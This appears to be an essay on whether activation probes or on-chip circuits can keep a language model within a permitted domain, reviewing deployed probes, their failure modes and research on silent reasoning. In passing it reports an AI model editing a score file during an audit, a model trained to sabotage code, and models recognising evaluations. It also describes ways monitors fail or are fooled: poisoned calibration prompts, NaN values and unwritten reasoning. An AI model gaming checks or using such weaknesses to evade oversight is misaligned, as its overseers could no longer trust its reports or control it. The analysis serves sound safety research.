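| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
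| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Keeping only the highest score raises more false alarms on long prompts, because they offer more opportunities for one. One design that kept the single highest-scoring token caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks, but training it this way was 22 times as expensive.

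Since the probe and the prompted classifier have different weaknesses, Kramár and colleagues combined them using two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers.

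That overall error depends on the thresholds, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service with huge numbers of honest users, but a regulator worried about nerve agents might weigh the errors differently.

Google has since drawn on these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The research covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well a probe could stop an answer partway through. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

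### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's system monitors answers as the model writes them, checking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system's probe combines activations from many layers because using fewer layers worked less well in their experiments.

Harmful material usually affects many consecutive tokens, while a false alarm may come from a single odd one. The researchers therefore trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probe raises no alarm. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This requires only one stored number per conversation, which would suit a circuit.

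If the probe's score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier scores the whole exchange. The system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination resists attacks better than either does alone.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

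People paid to attack the system spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that a probe can help enforce a rule about dangerous subjects against determined users. But the rule covers a few kinds of weapon, a much narrower target than everything outside tax law. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

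### A subject restriction in public use

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that apply to much broader subjects. When a filter triggers, a weaker model answers instead. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected this in under 5% of sessions, but users soon complained of false alarms. One immunologist said standard cancer terminology had set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?"

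*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules and updated its training data, and consulted experts on the changes to the rules. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology are now blocked less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, even though drug researchers need help with the same topics.

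OpenAI also filters by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its system first uses a fast classifier to determine whether a text concerns biology, then runs a more compute-intensive check on texts that do.

These are the closest things in wide use to restricting a model's subject matter, and they run in software. The changes to Fable 5 are also a reason not to fix such a rule permanently in a chip, because Anthropic had to redraw the boundary within two months, after seeing what people asked.

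### Learning the wrong cue

A probe can do well in tests by detecting something that merely accompanies the forbidden subject. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an example involving prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In applications used to train the probes, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are matching conversations without an attack. It also flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes.

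Adding harmless examples matched to the attacks reduced these figures to 17% and 11%, and the new probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. The same type of classifier trained on the standard data still flagged most of the harmless examples, so the improvement came from the data. Similarly, a probe trained to distinguish chemistry laboratory reports from tax forms might learn to recognise the layout of a report rather than the chemistry.

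*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests another way to make probes generalise. The system adds a question after the user's request, asking the model to classify it, and the probe reads the resulting activations. This improved detection on prompt datasets that weren't used to train the probe. Even a question that named no criterion helped, and naming the actual criterion improved results at low false-positive rates. However, the serving software has to add the question, so a circuit in the chip couldn't use this method on its own.

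### Moving a probe to a different setting

A probe may also have to work on activations slightly different from those it was trained on. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which added to 100 gives 101. A GPU may change the order of its additions when it handles a different number of requests at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations.

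In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri varied the batch size and number format and measured how often a probe's verdict on the same example changed. The study covered 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether text messages were spam.

| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The end of the prompt | 0.076% |
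| The twentieth generated token, all cases | 2.8% |
| The twentieth generated token, where the text matched | 0.15% |
| The twentieth generated token, where the text differed | 12.9% |

Most changes in the probe's verdicts during generation happened because rounding led the model to choose a different token, so the probe was then classifying a different text. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

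A probe on the prompt therefore transfers well between these batch sizes and number formats. Its transfer between GPUs is less clear. Some of Khatri's comparisons were between two NVIDIA models, the A100 and the L4, and gave results similar to those on a single GPU. But the number format changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects, and it tested no other manufacturer's chips. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive to such changes, because they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder examples.

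One combination, Gemma 3 4B in a 16-bit format, failed completely. It produced activations too large for the format to represent, which turned many later results into NaN ("not a number"). In standard arithmetic, NaN is never greater than a threshold, so a simple probe circuit would raise no alarm unless it separately checked for invalid numbers.

Updating a model can sharply raise the false-positive rate of a probe built for the earlier version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated release. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

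The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but scores had risen overall, so many harmless prompts now scored above the old threshold. Recalculating the threshold from a stored set of harmless prompts restored the intended false-positive rate in all nine tests of the study's first phase.

A probe with its threshold wired permanently into the chip couldn't be corrected in this way. But whoever supplies the stored prompts can manipulate an adjustable threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A regulator would therefore have to protect the stored prompts as carefully as the probe, and approve a new threshold with each version of the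 model.

### Eight numbers in a circuit

TERMon, the monitor that Sateesan and Dushku built, is much simpler than these probes. It guards a small image classifier with about 0.6 million parameters, which sorts pictures into ten classes such as cats and ships. For each picture, TERMon receives eight numbers:

- the average brightness of the input and how much it varies
- the average activation and the share of zeros in an early layer
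- the largest activation in a later layer
- the probability of the network's top answer, its lead over the second answer, and how evenly the probabilities are spread

The researchers used 50,000 pictures to calculate a normal range for each number in each class. The circuit raises a flag if any of the eight numbers falls outside the range for the class the network chose. It checks all the ranges at once, so a decision takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the circuit's top speed. The circuit used about 7% of the logic in a small programmable chip. In the prototype, however, an ordinary processor runs the network and calculates the eight numbers, so the 15 nanoseconds excludes most of the computation.

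| What the network processed | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal pictures, with intact weights | 1.03% |
| Normal pictures, with weights corrupted enough to reduce accuracy | 88.1% on average |
| Pictures with severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers, from another dataset | 13.6% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network, by two methods | 1.3% and 16.1% |

Corrupted weights are easy to detect because they tend to produce enormous activations. Altered contrast changes the variation in brightness, which TERMon measures directly. The house numbers differ in content from anything in the training set, but their eight statistics overlap with those of normal pictures that are hard for the network.

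To test whether eight features were too few, Sateesan and Dushku used a reference detector in software that considers several features together. It caught 4.9% of the house numbers with the same eight features and 5.4% with 232 features, including the average activation of every channel in three layers.

They also found that a detector can do fairly well overall but poorly when few false positives are allowed. One of the eight numbers, the spread of the probabilities, distinguished a normal picture from a house number in about 84% of pairs, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers.

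### Activation counters for language models

BARE-AI, the bit-flip detector from Rahaman and colleagues, measures more properties of each layer, including how often extreme values occur and how far the pattern of activations has drifted from the stored profile. It detected corrupted weights with 74% to 95% accuracy in small language models, including a Llama model with about one billion parameters.

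The researchers estimated that, for vision networks, the circuits would increase chip area by less than 4%, energy use by about 2.5% and running time by about 10%. Limiting the monitor to 20 counters would reduce the increase in running time to about 6%, which is still a noticeable loss for a data centre. Nobody knows whether these figures would hold for a large language model.

Neither team tested whether its monitor could recognise the subject of a language model's reasoning. Rahaman and colleagues leave even the effect of harmless changes in the input to future work. It's therefore unknown whether switching from tax to chemistry, or to poetry, would set off BARE-AI's alarm.

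There is also a reason to expect simple counters to do badly at this. Suppose a layer's two activations are 3 and 1 for a tax question, and 1 and 3 for a chemistry question. Both questions give the same average, maximum and number of zeros. A probe with weights 1 and −1 gives scores of 2 and −2, so it can tell them apart.

Averages and totals don't show which activations are large, and a model may represent a subject mostly through that pattern. BARE-AI's comparison with a stored profile keeps some of that information. A circuit meant to recognise subjects would probably need weights for individual activations, which would make it a probe.

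### How many alarms would be correct

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden work is rare. Let p be the share of inputs that are out of domain, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is out of domain, and a monitor has TERMon's rates of 13.6% for pictures from another dataset and 1.03% for normal ones. The table shows what would happen with a million inputs.

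| Type of input | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 1,000 | 136 |
| Permitted | 999,000 | 10,290 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,426 |

Only 136 of the 10,426 alarms, or about 1.3%, would be correct. If the chip halted after every alarm, it would interrupt about 76 permitted inputs for each out-of-domain input it stopped. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 out-of-domain inputs, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, because the 10,290 false alarms would remain.

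The detection rates in this calculation come from a small image classifier, and the misuse rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, so the result doesn't predict how a language-model monitor would perform. On a service with more misuse, a larger share of alarms would be correct, and a good probe on a language model could have much better error rates. But the formula applies to any detector, so a monitor for rare misuse needs an extremely low false-positive rate or some way to check its alarms.

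### A check on every token

Checking each token separately multiplies the opportunities for error. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of permitted tokens, and a single flag halts the answer. If the checks are independent, the chance of halting a permitted answer of 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

To match the 0.05% that Anthropic's whole system refused, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in two million per token.

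In a real model, the checks would not be independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. False alarms would therefore tend to come in groups. If they always came in groups of ten, the same rate per token would halt only about 1% of permitted answers. The 9.5% is therefore only an illustration of how small errors can add up, and an operator would have to measure the true figure on complete answers.

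### Repeated evidence and a second check

Requiring more than one flag can remove many false alarms. TERMon raises its final alarm only if at least two of the last three inputs have flags. If each input has a probability q of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of an alarm in a group of three is

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

For normal inputs, this reduces the false-positive rate from 1.03% to about 0.03%. For the house numbers, which are the forbidden inputs, detection also falls, from 13.6% to 5.0%. If one in every 1,000 groups of three inputs were entirely out of domain and the rest were entirely normal, about 14% of alarms would be correct, compared with 1.3% before.

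A stricter rule could make the monitor nearly useless for detecting the domain. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six inputs would produce only one false alarm in about 9 million normal inputs. It would still catch most damaged models within 12 inputs, because the damage persists from one input to the next. But if the monitor flags each house number with a probability of 13.6%, six house numbers in a row would trigger the rule only 0.4% of the time. Repeated evidence also helps little if the forbidden answer is short, or if a user asks one forbidden question among hundreds of permitted ones.

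A second, more accurate check can remove false alarms without waiting for more evidence. Suppose it cleared 99% of the false alarms in the example of a million inputs and kept 90% of the correct alarms. About 103 false alarms and 122 correct ones would remain, so just over half would be correct. Clearing 99% is plausible because, in Anthropic's trial, the probe escalated 55,000 of every million requests, but the complete system would have refused only 500.

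The second check can't catch anything the first one missed, so the first should be sensitive even if it causes many false alarms. It must also use few enough resources to run all the time, which is true of a probe and might be true of a circuit. The chip could slow the model until the second check is complete.

Anthropic's second check is a language model, far too large to fit in a small monitoring circuit. An operator could run it as attested software, but the decision to halt would then depend on a model that classifies text and has the same weaknesses as other text classifiers.

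## Reasoning that leaves no recognisable sign

A second check that reads text can judge only what the model has written. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which carry more information than the text, but it still works only if out-of-scope reasoning produces a sign it can recognise.

A model does all its work through its activations, so if it works on a different problem, some of those numbers must differ, and a complete record of them would contain the difference. But a detector needs a feature that out-of-scope reasoning has in common across many prompts and that permitted reasoning lacks. Recent experiments suggest that such features often exist, but the distinctions they mark don't always match the ones a rule would make.

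### Topic, goal and text

Suppose a pesticide company asks a tax assistant whether it can deduct the cost of destroying a banned chemical. The model may represent that the chemical is a nerve agent ingredient so that it can keep the chemistry out of its answer. The topic it represents then includes nerve agents, although its goal is to give safe tax advice and its text is about tax.

The table compares this with three other things the assistant might do.

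| What the assistant does | Topic represented | Goal | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the tax question and avoids the chemistry | Tax and nerve agents | Permitted | Tax |
| Answers the tax question while silently planning a synthesis | Tax and nerve agents | Forbidden | Tax |
| Prepares a return that it knows to be false | Tax | Forbidden | Tax |
| Refuses a request for a nerve agent | Nerve agents | Permitted | A refusal |

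A text filter would probably pass all four cases. A probe for nerve agents would flag both the careful answer and the secret synthesis but miss the false return. A detector would have to recognise the goal to get every case right.

A stricter rule that forbade the model to represent nerve agents at all would make the chip halt the model even when it was going to refuse a dangerous request. The model has to recognise such a request to refuse it, and recognising it means representing nerve agents.

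Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude read search results containing a hidden attack, patterns linked to the words "injection" and "fake" appeared in its activations. A monitor that treated any representation of an attack as misconduct would have flagged Claude for noticing the attack.

### Holding a word in mind while copying a sentence

Several recent experiments tested whether a model can represent something unrelated to the text it is writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a matching condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

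Lindsey obtained a concept vector for each word by recording the model's activations for that word and subtracting the average for many others. He then compared this vector, v, with the activations, a, at each token of the copied sentence:

similarity = (a · v) / (|a| |v|).

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The baseline was the similarity to other words the prompt hadn't mentioned.

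Every model represented a word above the baseline when told to think about it. Most also did so, though less strongly, when told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

These figures measure the strength of a representation, not how often a detector would catch it. The 16 examples that Lindsey plots for Claude Opus 4.1 vary widely. The word often appears strongly at a few tokens, in no obvious pattern, and weakly at the rest, so a monitor that sampled only some tokens could easily miss it.

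The representation had faded to the baseline by the final layer in Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models. A monitor that read only the final layer, or only the output probabilities that supply three of TERMon's eight numbers, would probably fail to detect it in Opus 4.1.

Lindsey also inserted concept vectors into the activations. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a separate test, he inserted an unrelated word's vector while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to name the word or to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did both tasks well above chance, which was 10% for naming the word. A model can therefore keep an internal concept separate from a text, but asking the model is an unreliable way to find out what it is representing.

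*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* examines avoidance more directly. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well a concept could be recovered from activations, written f, in three situations:

f(mentioned) > f(suppressed) ≫ f(absent).

A concept was much easier to recover from a model told to suppress it than from a model whose prompt never mentioned it. A topic probe may therefore respond to a model that is following an instruction to avoid the topic. The difference in signal between "mentioned" and "suppressed" concepts might help distinguish such a model from one that is working on the topic, but a weak signal could also come from a model that is working on the topic only slightly.

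### Reading silent calculations

For each word in Claude's vocabulary, Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call the set of patterns the J-space. They check which patterns are active to get a list of words that may appear nowhere in the output.

In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The copied sentence contained no arithmetic, but the list contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

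The patterns also affect the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the active patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

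This is the best evidence in favour of the premise. If a model can't carry out an elaborate plan without these patterns, they are a good place to look for forbidden plans. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the patterns in a band of intermediate layers, so a monitor might not need to read every layer. The storage would also be manageable. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, the patterns for 100 chemistry words would take up about 1.6 megabytes per layer at 16 bits per number.

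However, The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* points out that the method names only concepts that match a single word in the vocabulary, and that well-practised behaviour can bypass the patterns. In one of Anthropic's own tests, for example, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. It was plainly still using its knowledge of Spanish, but the pattern played no visible part. A model might also recall familiar chemistry without visibly using the matching pattern.

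The method has also detected signs of goals. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve, and the method detected "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, it detected "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of the response to an ordinary coding request. It detected no such words in an unmodified model.

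These cases are encouraging, because a subject probe would have detected only programming. But they don't establish an error rate, and the words are ambiguous, since "fraud" would presumably also appear when a tax assistant warned a client against committing it.

### Shared neurons and shared skills

Sorting internal states by subject is hard because one neuron responds to several concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents many of them as overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition.

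Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It could use these patterns:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 1 | 0 |
| Solvent | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Deadline | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron A helps represent all three concepts, so a value of −0.5 could mean either "solvent" or "deadline". A probe that uses both neurons does better. If its weights match the "solvent" pattern, it gives a score of 1 for "solvent" and −0.5 for either of the other concepts. But if "solvent" and "deadline" occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0) and the score falls to 0.5. A probe with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the solvent because the text also involved a deadline.

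Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves much more room to keep patterns apart, and the probes used on Gemini and Claude show that useful separation is possible. The example still explains why a probe that works on one mixture of concepts can fail on another.

General skills are a separate problem that a more accurate probe wouldn't solve, because harmless and harmful tasks use the same ones. The "nine" and "seven" in Anthropic's experiment could be steps in a tax calculation, a drug dose or a recipe for a weapon, and the arithmetic would be the same. Planning, comparing alternatives and checking for mistakes are also useful in every domain.

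Anthropic found that Claude can use the same internal representation for different tasks. Researchers replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match China. Detecting the "France" pattern would therefore not have revealed which question Claude was answering.

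To classify a calculation, a monitor would have to connect it with its purpose. Information about that purpose might be in another layer or thousands of tokens earlier. If a user has divided the task between conversations, the information might not be in the model at all.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

Written reasoning has made models somewhat easier to monitor. A model can do only a limited amount of work in one pass through its layers, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and uses them as input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working of a maths problem. The resulting text, called a chain of thought, gives a monitor a record of the steps.

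Models can answer increasingly long questions without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

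The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since reported a larger jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. At Redwood's rate of one doubling a year, an increase of that size would take nearly three years. The studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and success in competition maths doesn't show that a model could work out a chemical synthesis without written steps.

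AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining, the initial stage of training, also reason better without writing. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more intelligent.

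A monitor that reads the chain of thought may therefore find nothing wrong even when the model has done forbidden work. It remains useful for longer tasks, which still need written steps. But the trend toward silent reasoning strengthens the case for enforcing a rule against the reasoning itself with monitors that read activations, where silent reasoning has to take place.

### What the limit theorem leaves open

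Activation monitors can also fail when a model or user tries to defeat them. Filters have a theoretical limit too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful request.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that such models exist, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network in which thieves stole more than $60 million.

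The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but some filters may still work well in practice. A filter that caught 95% of the harmful requests a service normally receives would be consistent with the theorem, because most of those requests don't come from the best possible attacker. Average performance has to be measured, and it can change if the users change.

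The theorem also concerns filters without full access to the model's internals. A probe has far less computing power than the model, but it can read results that the model has already computed. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a probe can succeed.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The narrower implication for hardware is that a small circuit outside the model, reading only prompts, can't offer a guarantee that holds for every model. A filter as capable as the model would avoid the theorem's condition on speed, but Ball and colleagues point out that someone would have to ensure the filter itself was safe.

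### The missing experiment

The experiments on silent concepts show that activations can contain information missing from the text, but not whether a monitor can use that information to keep a model within a permitted domain. A direct test would have a language model perform permitted and forbidden tasks internally while writing exactly the same words.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) comes close to testing whether activations reveal a model's task when its text doesn't. It studies activation oracles, which are models that interpret another model's activations. The model under study has a hidden concept, and in one condition its response is a fixed, neutral text, so an oracle can't get the concept from the words. Another condition uses unrelated questions, such as 15 × 27, to check whether the oracle is inventing its answers. But recovering a hidden concept only identifies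 a topic, not the task the model is performing.

The missing experiment could use harmless subjects, with tax as the authorised domain and chemistry, chess or music as stand-ins for forbidden ones.

1. Each prompt contains a tax problem, a problem from another subject and a neutral sentence to copy.
2. The prompt tells the model which problem to solve silently while it copies the sentence. The order of the problems varies, so that the instruction alone doesn't give away the subject.
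3. The researchers record the activations during the copied sentence, and ask for the solution only afterwards, to confirm that the model did the work.
4. They train a monitor on some of these subjects, set its threshold and then make no further changes.
5. They test it on subjects that were absent from its training, and report how many permitted tasks it flags and how many forbidden tasks it misses.

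Putting both problems in every prompt keeps the topics the same, so a monitor that only detected mentions of chemistry would flag the tax tasks as well. The problems should also be equally difficult, or the monitor might learn to detect effort instead of subject. Another set of prompts could tell the model to avoid the chemistry problem, to test the case of the careful tax assistant.

The experiment would need to be large. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent permitted tasks, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's two-stage system would have refused, would take about 6,000 such tasks with no false alarms. The oracle study has about 300 recordings in each condition, but the fixed-text condition includes three copies of each text, so it has only about 100 distinct texts.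 No false alarms on those texts would show only that the rate was below about 3%.

Even a large experiment might not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because models can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that translates activations into sentences. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method revealed signs of Claude recognising an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Researchers running such an experiment would therefore also need to run the fixed monitor on ordinary permitted work and count its false alarms.

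Good results on new subjects would be the first direct evidence that a monitor can detect when a model leaves its permitted domain, even for a subject the monitor was not trained on. A monitor that succeeded only on subjects from its training could still enforce a list of forbidden topics. But a chip meant to restrict a model to tax law would need a monitor that also recognised subjects nobody had thought to list.
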